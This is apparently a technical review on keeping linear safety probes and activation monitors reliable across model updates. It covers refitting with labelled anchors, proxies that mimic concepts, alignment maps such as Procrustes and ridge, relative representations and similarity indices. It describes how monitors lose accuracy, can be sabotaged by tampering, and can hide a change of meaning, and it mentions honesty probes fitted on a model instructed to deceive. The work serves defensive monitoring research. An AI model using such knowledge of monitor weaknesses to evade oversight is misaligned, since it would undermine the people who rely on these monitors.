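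The largest measured turn in a probe's direction comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. The study fine-tuned Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B for 50 steps, and refitted a probe for harmful text after every step on the same 1,500 labelled completions. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, which left the old direction no closer to the new one than a random direction would be. Some of that angle may be fitting noise, since different directions can separate the same examples. Fresh linear probes on the resulting models still had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the originals, so the concept remained readable.

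In runs where the probe stayed frozen, the activations for harmful and harmless completions instead drifted together along the probe's direction until the harmful ones fell below its threshold. The two classes remained separable, so a new threshold alone might have repaired much of the damage.

A model can also get worse at using information that a probe can still read. Ravulapalli and Chadha studied reinforcement learning on code, and in one setting the share of prompts on which the model recalled the right task fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. They detected no trend in the accuracy of refitted probes over those steps, although they warn that this does not prove the information stayed constant. A refitted probe can measure what the activations contain, but the model's answers need a separate test.

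### How many labels a refit needs

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* measured how a probe's error falls as labels are added, using between 32 and a million labels per probe. For judging whether statements are true, the error *E* of a probe on a Qwen2.5 model approximately follows

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*),

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *D* is the number of labels and *B* is 3,400. The term *E*(*N*) = 0.15 · *N*^(−0.22) is the lowest error the probe reaches with unlimited labels. With no labels, the formula gives an error of 0.5, which is chance. The table converts its predictions to AUROC.

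| Labels | 7-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

These estimates are rough, typically off by 0.03 and at most by 0.115. When the study fitted each model separately, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while the largest needed 240.

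The formula describes a probe that reads every layer at every token. A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token does better with few labels, by as much as 0.28 AUROC at 32 labels. The larger probe starts to outperform it at about 10,000 labels on models with at least 14 billion parameters, and at about 32,000 on smaller models. The simple probe is therefore the better starting point with a few hundred anchors.

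The task matters at least as much as the probe. These statements came in closely matched true and false pairs, which made them difficult to classify. On several publicly available safety datasets, probes came close to their best performance with 32 labels, but a classifier that only counted words could predict the labels in many of those datasets. A refit that succeeds with very few anchors may therefore track an easy cue instead of the intended concept.

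The same anchors can give a more accurate probe after post-training. With 1,000 labels, a simple probe had an error of 0.21 on the OLMo-3 7B base model and 0.14 to 0.16 on its post-trained versions. With a million labels, the error was 0.111 on the base model and 0.096 after post-training. Most of the improvement had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Ravulapalli and Chadha found the same timing in OLMo-2-7B, where probe accuracy for the correct task rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at that stage and then levelled off.

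The gain is not universal, since two post-trained models with 27 billion parameters had slightly higher errors than the trend for base models predicted. Where it does occur, matching the old probe's AUROC is too low a standard for a refit, because a probe on the new checkpoint should be able to do better.

### Moving stored class averages

Researchers in continual learning, where one network learns a series of tasks, have faced a version of this problem for years. Training on a new task usually causes a sharp drop in accuracy on earlier ones, known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on five classes and then on five others. They then reset the highest layers to their weights from before the second task. This raised accuracy on the first task significantly, and much more than resetting the same number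 of the lowest layers did. The lower layers evidently still produced much of the information that the old upper layers used.

Some continual-learning methods cannot keep old inputs, for example because of privacy rules, so they store only each class's average activation, called a prototype. The network assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. With two classes, this is the same as a difference-in-means probe with its threshold halfway between the averages, so updating the two prototypes re-anchors the probe.

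Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, estimated how far each old prototype had moved from the movement of images in the new task. Let *z*ᵢ be image *i*'s activation before training on that task and *z*ᵢ′ its activation afterwards. If μ is the old prototype, the rule is

μ′ = μ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ (*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ) / Σᵢ *a*ᵢ, with *a*ᵢ = e^(−‖*z*ᵢ − μ‖² / 2σ²).

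The weight *a*ᵢ is larger for images nearer the old prototype, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. Suppose σ is 0.3 and two new images are at distances 0.3 and 0.6 from the prototype, so their weights are 0.61 and 0.14. If training moves them in the same direction by 0.2 and 0.8, the rule moves the prototype by 0.31. After each new task, the method applies the rule again to the prototypes it has already moved.

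Yu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, divided into six tasks. The table gives the average accuracy across all six tasks after training on the last one.

| Treatment of the network after the first task | Original prototypes | Moved prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4% | 49.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changing important weights | 54.2% | 56.4% |
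| No further training | 50.3% | – |

Moving the prototypes recovered much of the performance lost in ordinary fine-tuning, but the result was still slightly worse than not retraining the network. Limiting the drift first and then correcting what remained worked best.

Later methods replace the weighted average with other estimates of the drift. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) describes them as maps applied to stored prototypes. Goswami and colleagues (2024) alter current images until the old network's activations for them lie near an old prototype, then measure how far those activations move in the new network. Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) train a network to perform the mapping. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* aligns the old and new activations in both directions and requires that an activation mapped forward and back return to where it started. *Compensating Distribution Drifts in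 Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2025) addresses drift in vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

All these methods exist because the old inputs are missing. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) explains that a learner without those inputs cannot directly compute the new averages for old classes, and that outdated prototypes bias its predictions towards the most recent classes. Anyone with stored anchors can simply average the anchors' new activations. This is also safer, because Yu and colleagues' rule assumes that an old class moved in the same way as nearby new images. If the old class moved differently, the rule still produces a prototype, but in the wrong place.

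### Why a successful refit may have found a different concept

Labelled anchors can show whether a probe reads the intended concept or a correlated proxy only if the two disagree on some of the anchors. Suppose a proxy, such as the presence of alarming words, agrees with the concept on 95% of natural inputs. If *n* anchors are randomly drawn from these inputs, the probability that none of them separates the two is 0.95^*n*, which is 0.36 for 20 anchors and 0.08 for 50. The table gives this probability for other levels of agreement.

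| Proxy agrees with concept on | 20 anchors | 50 anchors | 200 anchors | 1,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of inputs | 0.12 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.08 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.13 | under 0.001 |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

If the proxy disagrees with the concept on a small fraction *d* of inputs, about 3/*d* random anchors give a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. For *d* = 0.05, that is about 60 anchors. The calculation assumes independent draws, so anchors from one template are less likely to include a disagreement than the same number drawn independently.

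One separating case is rarely enough, because a probe can fit a single exception without changing how it treats similar inputs, and a single mistake on a test set looks like ordinary error.

Even a large random test set may not reveal that a refitted probe detects the proxy instead of the concept. Suppose the two disagree on 5% of positives and 5% of negatives. A perfect detector of the proxy then catches 95% of the positives and flags 5% of the negatives, for an AUROC of 0.95. The median AUROC of Duan's probes for harmful requests was 0.946 before any update. A refitted probe could therefore match the old probe's score while detecting only the proxy.

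It can be hard to tell whether a refitted probe detects a concept or only words associated with it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, one fine-tuned model answered a request about a bomb with a harmless dessert recipe. A freshly fitted harm probe scored the recipe as harmless overall but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper interprets this as a sign that harm is still detectable in the model, but a probe for alarming words would produce the same pattern.

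The performance of the same study's honesty probes depended heavily on the source of their labels. The probes were fitted on examples of a model instructed to deceive. On the original Qwen3-14B, before any fine-tuning, they reached an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples from that source but only 0.73 on a test of lying under pressure. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.99 and 0.69 to 0.72. Testing only on the original source would have missed this weakness both before and after fine-tuning.

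A successful refit shows that something in the new activations matches the labels, but not that it is the old concept. Distinguishing the concept from its likely proxies takes far fewer anchors when the anchors are chosen from cases where the concept and proxies disagree than when they are sampled at random.

### Checking whether the probe has merely learned the labels

A refit can also succeed because the probe itself has learned the labels, even if the network does not represent the concept. A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can almost always fit any labelling of 50 examples, so its accuracy on those examples is uninformative. Testing on other examples can detect a probe that has memorised individual inputs, but it can miss one that has memorised a label for each word, because the same words appear in the test set.

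Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks in 2019 to detect when a probe can learn arbitrary labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* describes a control task as one that assigns a random label to each distinct word and trains a probe to predict those labels from the activations. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that reaches 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. If it reaches 90% on the control, it can learn almost any labels for familiar words, so its success on the real task is weak evidence of what the network represents.

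Someone re-anchoring a probe can run a control task on each new checkpoint with the same layer, number of labels and regularisation. In a control task, each word keeps the same random label in the training and test sets, so memorising words raises the probe's test score. Shuffling the labels of individual anchors is a weaker test. The probe can't learn anything from shuffled labels that carries over to new inputs, so its test score falls to about chance even if it can memorise words.

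A probe can have high selectivity and still read a proxy instead of the intended concept. If the network already represents alarming language along one direction, a simple probe can easily read that direction but fail on random word labels, which would give it high selectivity for the wrong concept.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* relied on paired examples instead of control tasks. The two examples in each pair differ only in the part of the text that decides the label. For instance, one request is for a printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes, and its harmless counterpart is for one that can produce stage money. This removes most cues from the surrounding words, but some can remain in the part that changes. Some of the true and false statements in the study's test set gave a person's first name. A classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on these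 from spelling, because a true first name usually resembles part of the full name in the same sentence.

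## Mapping new activations back to the old coordinates without labels

Refitting a probe requires labelled anchors, which may be unavailable because the probe's makers deleted the labelled texts or because privacy rules prevent them from sharing the texts. Unlabelled text can partly replace these anchors if the old probe and both checkpoints are still available. Running the same texts through both checkpoints gives pairs of old and new activations. A function fitted to these pairs, called an alignment map, can then convert new activations back to the coordinates that the old probe uses.

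The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect at least several hundred reference texts, which need no labels.
2. Run each text through both checkpoints and record the activation at the probe's layer and position. With *n* texts and *d* entries per activation, the old activations form a table *X* with *n* rows and *d* columns, and the new ones form a table *Y* of the same size.
3. Subtract each column's mean, separately in *X* and *Y*, and store both sets of means.
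4. Fit a map that turns each row of *Y* into an approximation of the matching row of *X*.
5. Check the map on reference texts that the fit did not use.
6. To score a new input, subtract the new mean from its activation, apply the map, add the old mean, and apply the old probe with its old standardisation.

A linear map adds no cost when the probe is running. If *M* is the map and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the old and new means, the score of a new activation *y* is

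score(*y*) = (*y* − *ȳ*)*Mw* + *x̄* · *w* + *b*.

The vector *Mw* is the same for every input, so the tester can compute it once and use it as the probe's new direction. Mapping activations back to the old coordinates is therefore equivalent to mapping the probe forward into the new ones. A tester can also compose maps across several checkpoints.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

The most restrictive common map is orthogonal Procrustes, which can only rotate or reflect the activations. Schönemann published its general solution in 1966. The map is a matrix *R* with *R*′*R* = *I*, where the prime marks a transpose and *I* is the identity matrix. It preserves every distance and angle. The best *R* minimises ‖*YR* − *X*‖², the sum of squared differences between the mapped new activations and the old ones. Because *R* preserves lengths, this sum expands to

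‖*YR* − *X*‖² = ‖*Y*‖² + ‖*X*‖² − 2 tr(*R*′*Y*′*X*),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on *R*, so the best *R* makes tr(*R*′*Y*′*X*) as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition writes *Y*′*X* as *USV*′, where *U* and *V* are orthogonal and *S* is diagonal with entries *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, none of them negative. Substituting this gives

tr(*R*′*USV*′) = tr(*ZS*) = Σᵢ *z*ᵢᵢ*s*ᵢ, with *Z* = *V*′*R*′*U*.

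*Z* is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when *Z* is the identity, which gives *R* = *UV*′.

The earlier example of coordinate drift is small enough to solve by hand. An update rotated the activations by 90 degrees, which moved harm from the first coordinate to the second. Suppose four reference texts had old activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and now have (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both sets already have a mean of zero. Each entry of *Y*′*X* is the sum, over the four texts, of one new coordinate times one old coordinate, so *Y*′*X* has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0).

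Its singular value decomposition has *U* with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), singular values 8 and 2, and *V* equal to the identity, so *R* = *UV*′ equals *U*. It maps the new activation (0, 2) back to (2, 0), as it should. The old probe direction *w* = (2, 0) becomes *Rw* = (0, 2), which reads the second coordinate, where harm is now represented.

A rotation cannot undo stretching or shrinking. If the update had also halved the harm coordinate, the first two texts would now be at (0, 1) and (0, −1). *Y*′*X* would have rows (0, −2) and (4, 0), which gives the same *R*. The mapped activations would be (1, 0) and (−1, 0) instead of (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The ranking would still be right, but the spread would be halved, so the old threshold would no longer give the intended error rates.

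The number of reference texts limits how much of the rotation can be determined. After centring, 600 texts span at most 599 dimensions, so in a 4,096-dimensional space the rotation is undetermined in the remaining dimensions. Any part of the concept that lies in those dimensions is lost or rotated arbitrarily.

### Ridge regression and canonical correlation analysis

Ridge regression allows any linear map *B*, including ones that stretch some directions and mix others. It minimises

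‖*YB* − *X*‖² + λ‖*B*‖², with the solution *B* = (*Y*′*Y* + λ*I*)⁻¹*Y*′*X*.

The penalty λ keeps the map from fitting noise, but it also shrinks the result. If the squared reference activations along a direction sum to *s*², ridge multiplies the unpenalised fit along that direction by *s*²/(*s*² + λ). In the pure rotation example, the sums are 2 for the first new coordinate and 8 for the second, so with λ = 2, ridge keeps 50% of the fit along the first and 80% along the second. A probe *w* = (1, 1) in the old space should become (−1, 1) in the new space, but ridge gives (−0.5, 0.8), which is 13 degrees off.

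Directions in which the reference texts vary little therefore shrink most. This is a problem for a harm probe if the reference texts are encyclopaedia sentences, which hardly vary in harmfulness. For two checkpoints of one training run, a natural alternative would be to penalise the map's distance from the identity, which would leave poorly measured directions where they were instead of shrinking them towards zero.

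Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each table such that the texts' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of directions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The user first whitens both tables, rescaling them so that the texts vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. The singular value decomposition of the product of the whitened tables then gives the paired directions, and its singular values are the correlations. Any invertible linear change to either table leaves the correlations unchanged, which is why CCA also serves as a similarity index. To map new activations to the old coordinates, the user rotates the whitened new activations onto the whitened old ones and then undoes the old whitening.

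| Method | Changes it can undo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Shifts (through centring), rotations, reflections | Leaves stretched directions stretched |
| Ridge regression | Approximately any invertible linear change | Shrinks directions in which the reference texts vary little |
| CCA | Any invertible linear change | Gives directions that are mostly noise the same weight as the rest |

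CCA also needs many texts. If there are more dimensions than texts, it can find perfect correlations between two unrelated tables, so the user has to reduce the number of dimensions first or add a penalty.

### Describing inputs by their distances to reference texts

Moschella and colleagues introduced a method in 2023 that needs no fitted map. Their relative representations replace an input's activation with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of reference texts. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used angles as the measure. If *h*(*x*) is the activation of input *x* and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the reference texts, the new description of *x* is

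*r*(*x*) = [θ(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*₁)), …, θ(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*ₖ))], where θ(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u* · *v* / ‖*u*‖‖*v*‖).

A probe trained on these *k* angles can run on any model that can process the reference texts, even if that model's activations have a different number of dimensions. An existing probe on raw activations cannot be converted to use angles, so someone has to train the angle-based probe while the labels are still available.

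Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a common factor doesn't change the angles between them, but shifting them can. Suppose an input is at (1, 1) and two reference texts are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the input is 45 degrees from each. If an update adds (1, 0) to all three, the angles become 27 and 18 degrees. Subtracting the reference texts' mean before computing the angles removes this problem.

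Bakker and Louizos mainly tested transfer between independently trained models. Their "global" probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so layers don't have to be matched between models. For each target model, they chose the source probe that had worked best on their other labelled models. Depending on the kind of task, its AUROC above chance averaged between 85% and 99% of that of an angle-based probe trained on the target. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of entries, so ordinary probes can be moved directly between the two models, but they did no better than chance on the trivia and safety tasks.

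Transfer sometimes failed even though the target model represented the property. Transferred probes for predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that a concept has been erased.

Bakker and Louizos's tests after fine-tuning are closer to the problem of successive checkpoints. They trained probes on two sizes of Qwen2.5 to distinguish the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals with LoRA or QLoRA. The table gives the range of AUROC loss, in hundredths, across each model's four updates.

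| Probe | Activations used for the reference texts | Loss, 3-billion-parameter model | Loss, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | – | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Angles, one layer | Old | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Angles, one layer | New | 2.6 to 7.6 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| Angles, six layers joined | Old | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Angles, six layers joined | New | 3.2 to 6.5 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

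The six-layer probe was clearly the most stable, but immunity to rotation probably isn't the reason. With the old reference activations, the probe measures angles between a new activation and vectors stored from the previous checkpoint, and those angles change if the space rotates. Running the reference texts through the new checkpoint makes the angles unaffected by rotation again, but this regularly helped only the one-layer probes and made the six-layer probe worse in several cases. The ordinary probes each read a single layer, so part of the six-layer probe's advantage may come from reading more layers rather than from using angles.

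### Why two studies of repair disagree

Duan tested alignment maps on 216 combinations of probe and update, with 54 for each of the four monitors. A separate map for each model, update and layer mapped the new activations back to the old coordinates, and the frozen probe scored them. The prompts used to fit the maps did not overlap with the test prompts. In 105 combinations, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need a repair. Mapping repaired the other 111, so none needed new labels.

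A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. This rule is lenient, since a probe that had dropped from 0.95 to 0.75 would pass at 0.85, but typical results were far better than it required. The personal-information monitor had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the maps returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness monitor ended slightly above its original level. Duan also tried random rotations, and maps fitted to shuffled pairs of old and new activations. Both made the probes much worse, so the benefit depended on the correct pairing.

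Shire and Kim got a less favourable result with maps fitted on their 1,000 stored harmless prompts. They kept both the probe and its threshold, and counted how often the false-positive rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Updates | Off target with ridge | Off target with Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| Base models and their successors, plain text | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Other public updates | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
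| Their own fine-tuning runs | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Shire and Kim's mapped probes all passed Duan's limits on AUROC, but so had the unmapped ones. The two studies therefore tested different repairs. Duan tried to restore a lost ranking, while Shire and Kim tried to return scores to their old scale, which their maps often failed to do. Duan judged the repairs by AUROC alone, so they may also have failed to restore the old scale. Anyone who uses a map should measure the false-positive rate afterwards and, if necessary, set a new threshold.

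Shrinkage could explain why ridge did worse than Procrustes, because compressing the scores changes how many of them exceed a fixed threshold. However, Shire and Kim's prediction of how much each map would compress the scores failed. The fitting texts may also matter. A ridge map they fitted on the probe's own training prompts and 1,000 more harmful prompts was not clearly worse than leaving the probe alone in any of seven updates, although they had expected it to be worse in at least four.

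Which map did better also depended on how strongly the probe was regularised. Averaged over layers, Procrustes kept the false-positive rate closer to its target than ridge did in six of seven updates when regularisation was weak, but in only two of seven with the stronger regularisation chosen for accuracy.

One advantage of maps over setting a new threshold is that they are harder to sabotage. The kind of tampering that made a new threshold useless changed a mapped probe's false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases, all with ridge.

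A simpler repair, which doesn't need paired texts, recalculates the means and standard deviations in the probe's standardisation and keeps everything else. Shire and Kim found that this brought the false-positive rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target when the texts had the same balance of harmful and harmless prompts as the probe's training set. With simulated user traffic, of which 1% was harmful, the rate was 5 to 24 times the target. The original means came from data that was half harmful, so subtracting the mean of mostly harmless traffic puts an ordinary harmless prompt about halfway between the two classes. A paired map avoids this error because both of its means come from the same texts.

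In the anonymous study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B that Shire and Kim summarise, alignment without labels closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes, but it sometimes fell short of the refitted probe and could even do worse than the frozen one. Using the frozen probe unchanged is therefore a strong baseline between close checkpoints, and a map should have to beat it.

### Which maps and probes transfer best

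*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of maps. It uses six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 30 ordered pairs of source and target. The models were trained independently and are not checkpoints of one run, so the maps had to correct for much larger differences than an ordinary update would cause. The results are therefore better evidence about which methods tolerate an imperfect map than about how large the errors would be between checkpoints.

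For each pair, they ran 600 sentences from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension texts, through both models. They recorded the last token's activation at 60% of each model's depth and fitted a map between the two models' activations. Several other maps reproduced the activations of held-out sentences better than Procrustes, but all of them transferred probes less well.

| Map | Average cosine with the true activation | Median AUROC of transferred probes, four tasks |
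|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Whitened rotation, closely related to CCA | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Ridge, kernel ridge and two neural networks | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.81 to 0.85 |

With more text (20,000 sentences), Procrustes reached 0.89 and still outperformed the flexible maps, although those maps fitted the sentences even better than before.

Alpman and Altun trace this to the uneven shrinkage that the ridge formula predicts. In the SQuAD activations, the top quarter of directions held 97% of the variance, so a map could fit the sentences well even if it was inaccurate in the other directions. But a truthfulness probe had 20% of its weight in those other directions, and a probe on maths problems had 40%. With 20,000 sentences, ridge shrank the lowest-variance quarter seven times as much as the top quarter. The cosine between a transferred probe and one trained on the target model was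 0.43 for Procrustes and at most 0.14 for the flexible maps. A map can therefore have a low error on held-out reference texts without preserving the concept.

The type of probe mattered as well. Alpman and Altun varied it continuously, with the direction

*w*(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γ*vI*]⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and *v* is their average variance per dimension. When γ is close to 0, the probe corrects for correlations between entries, much as weakly regularised logistic regression does. When γ is 1, the formula gives the difference in means. The table shows the AUROC on the target model for the 12 pairs they tested first.

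| Task | Transferred, γ = 0.001 | Transferred, difference in means | Transferred, tuned logistic regression | Difference in means trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf, Anthropic's safety conversations | 0.940 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| XSTest | 0.866 | 0.970 | 0.911 | 0.976 |
| TruthfulQA, true and false answers | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| MATH-500, maths problems | 0.608 | 0.776 | 0.705 | 0.787 |

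Transfer improved on all four tasks as γ rose to 1. On TruthfulQA, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the probe's AUROC on the source model from 0.93 to 0.87 but slightly raised it on the target model. The setting that works best on the source model therefore may not transfer best. For example, tuning logistic regression by cross-validation on the source model chose too little regularisation for good transfer.

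A probe that corrects for correlations cancels unrelated features against each other, as in Marks and Tegmark's example. The cancellation relies on low-variance directions. Alpman and Altun found that these match much less well between models than high-variance directions do, so an imperfect map spoils the cancellation. Their other explanations had less support. They had expected the losses to come from probe weight outside the span of the 600 sentences, but found no such relationship. They had also expected the gap between the two kinds of probe to close with more training data, but it didn't close on any of the four tasks.

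They also compared Procrustes with relative representations. Procrustes had a higher AUROC than the version that joins all layers, by 0.11 with logistic probes and 0.19 with difference-in-means probes. On XSTest, with thresholds set to flag 5% of safe prompts, difference-in-means probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts after Procrustes and 41% with relative representations. The single-layer version of relative representations was more competitive. It reached 0.80 on MATH-500, where Procrustes reached 0.74 with a logistic probe and 0.80 with a difference-in-means probe. But it did badly when the test prompts came from a different source than the training prompts. On one such test of prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input), it scored 0.43 without centring and 0.61 with it, while Procrustes scored 0.85.

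The single-layer comparison used SQuAD sentences as reference texts for both methods. Bakker and Louizos had taken their reference texts from the task's own dataset, which may suit a method that describes every input by its distance to those texts.

A probe trained directly on the target model needed only a modest number of labelled examples to match one transferred with the best map: at most four on XSTest, about 20 on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 on MATH-500. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available. Transfer worked less well for sycophancy, partly because the label records whether the model itself gives in to the user, so two models can need different labels for the same prompt.

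### How a good map can hide a change of meaning

An alignment map is fitted to reproduce the old activations from the new ones. If the update changed what a direction responds to, a flexible map may reconstruct the old response from other information in the new activations. The old probe then works again, so its score doesn't reveal the change.

Suppose the old checkpoint represents harm in its first coordinate and alarming wording in its second, each as either 1 or −1. After the update, the second coordinate is the same, but the first is the average of the two old coordinates. The probe reads the first coordinate and flags anything above 0. The table shows the probe's readings if the maps are fitted on equal numbers of all four kinds of request.

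| Request | Old checkpoint | New, no map | New, after Procrustes | New, after least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Harmful, bland words | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Harmless, alarming words | −1 | 0 | −0.32 | −1 |
| Harmless, bland words | −1 | −1 | −0.63 | −1 |

Without a map, the score for a harmless request such as "How can I kill a Python process?" moves from −1 to the threshold. Least squares, which is ridge without the penalty, recovers the old harm value as twice the first coordinate minus the second, and so restores every score exactly. Procrustes cannot do this, so its scores still partly reflect the change. But if the upper layers still use the first coordinate to decide whether to refuse, the network has begun to react to alarming words. The repaired probe's AUROC would not reveal this, because it is 1 under either map.

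Rigid maps are not safe either. If an update swapped the two coordinates, Procrustes would swap them back and fit perfectly. The fit would not show whether the update was harmless drift or a change in how the network uses the concept of harm, because that depends on what the upper layers do with each coordinate, which the map does not capture.

The same danger is easier to see in a repair that doesn't fit a map. The tester can score the reference texts with the old probe on the old checkpoint, then train a new probe to predict those scores from the new activations. The old probe's outputs, including its mistakes, serve as the labels. Alpman and Altun found that this method matched Procrustes when the texts came from the task itself, with a median AUROC of 0.90 for both, but did worse by 0.03 with SQuAD sentences.

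Reference texts that contain the concept let a tester measure its direction well, but they also give the map the examples it needs to hide a change. Neutral texts give it fewer such examples, because a map cannot learn to subtract alarming wording from harm if neither varies in the texts. A tester can therefore fit one map on neutral texts and another on texts that contain the concept, then compare each map's scores with the old checkpoint's scores on held-out concept texts, including ones where the concept and its likely proxies disagree.

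| Map fitted on neutral text | Map fitted on concept text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the old scores | Reproduces them | The concept moved along with the rest of the space |
| Does not | Reproduces them | The concept changed in its own way, or the neutral text did not cover its direction |
| Does not | Does not | The old distinction is no longer available to a linear map, or there were too few texts |

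The second row is ambiguous, and Alpman and Altun's results show how much coverage can matter. On the prompt-injection test, a difference-in-means probe had an AUROC of 0.78 when they fitted the map on 600 SQuAD sentences and 0.91 when they used unlabelled prompts from the task. The models had never shared coordinates, so this gap is not evidence of a change of meaning. A mixture of prose, code, conversations and text in ten other languages reached 0.89 with the same number of texts. Most of the gain came from variety, so a varied neutral set is a better starting point than a uniform one.

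If the neutral map reproduces the old scores for several concepts of similar difficulty but not for harm, poor coverage becomes a less likely explanation. None of these studies introduced a known change of meaning to test whether a map would conceal it, so it is unknown how often the comparison would detect one.

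## Comparing whole representations with similarity indices

A similarity index is a single number for how alike two sets of activations are. Computing it requires only reference texts that both checkpoints have processed, with no labels or probe, so it is an easy way to measure how much an update changed a model. But the index summarises thousands of dimensions, and a concept may occupy only one of them.

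The common indices start from the centred tables *X* and *Y* of the previous section, whose rows are the old and new activations of the same texts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks:

CKA = ‖*Y*′*X*‖² / (‖*X*′*X*‖ · ‖*Y*′*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Its numerator also equals tr(*XX*′*YY*′), and the entries of *XX*′ are the dot products between pairs of texts. CKA therefore compares which texts lie close together in each checkpoint, and no coordinate in one checkpoint has to match a coordinate in the other.

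The Procrustes distance is the squared error that remains after the best rotation of *Y* onto *X*. If the tester first scales each table so that its squared entries sum to 1, the distance is 2 − 2Σ*s*ᵢ, where the *s*ᵢ are the singular values of *Y*′*X*. The sum Σ*s*ᵢ is then a similarity between 0 and 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA depends on Σ*s*ᵢ² instead, which gives the largest singular values more influence.

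Mean CCA is the average of the correlations ρᵢ between the paired directions that canonical correlation analysis finds. Two variants try to limit the influence of directions that are mostly noise. SVCCA first reduces each table to its largest principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the texts vary most, and usually keeps enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. PWCCA keeps every direction but takes a weighted average,

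PWCCA = Σ *a*ᵢρᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ, with *a*ᵢ = Σⱼ |*h*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ|,

where *h*ᵢ lists the texts' positions along the *i*-th paired direction in *X* and *x*ⱼ is the *j*-th column of *X*. Directions that account for more of the old activations get more weight.

| Index | Changes to the activations that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling |
| Procrustes distance between scaled tables | The same |
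| Mean CCA | Shifts and any invertible linear change |
| SVCCA | Shifts and any invertible linear change that keeps the same components in the analysis |
| PWCCA | Shifts and uniform rescaling |

### The case for CKA

Kornblith and colleagues objected to mean CCA because invertible linear transformations of the representations don't change it. They proved that any index with this property has the same value for all representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. For example, CCA finds perfect correlations between unrelated tables when there are too few texts.

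They also argued that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes later training. Networks trained from different random initial weights also tend to agree on their largest components, and an index that disregards scale counts that agreement no more than agreement on small ones.

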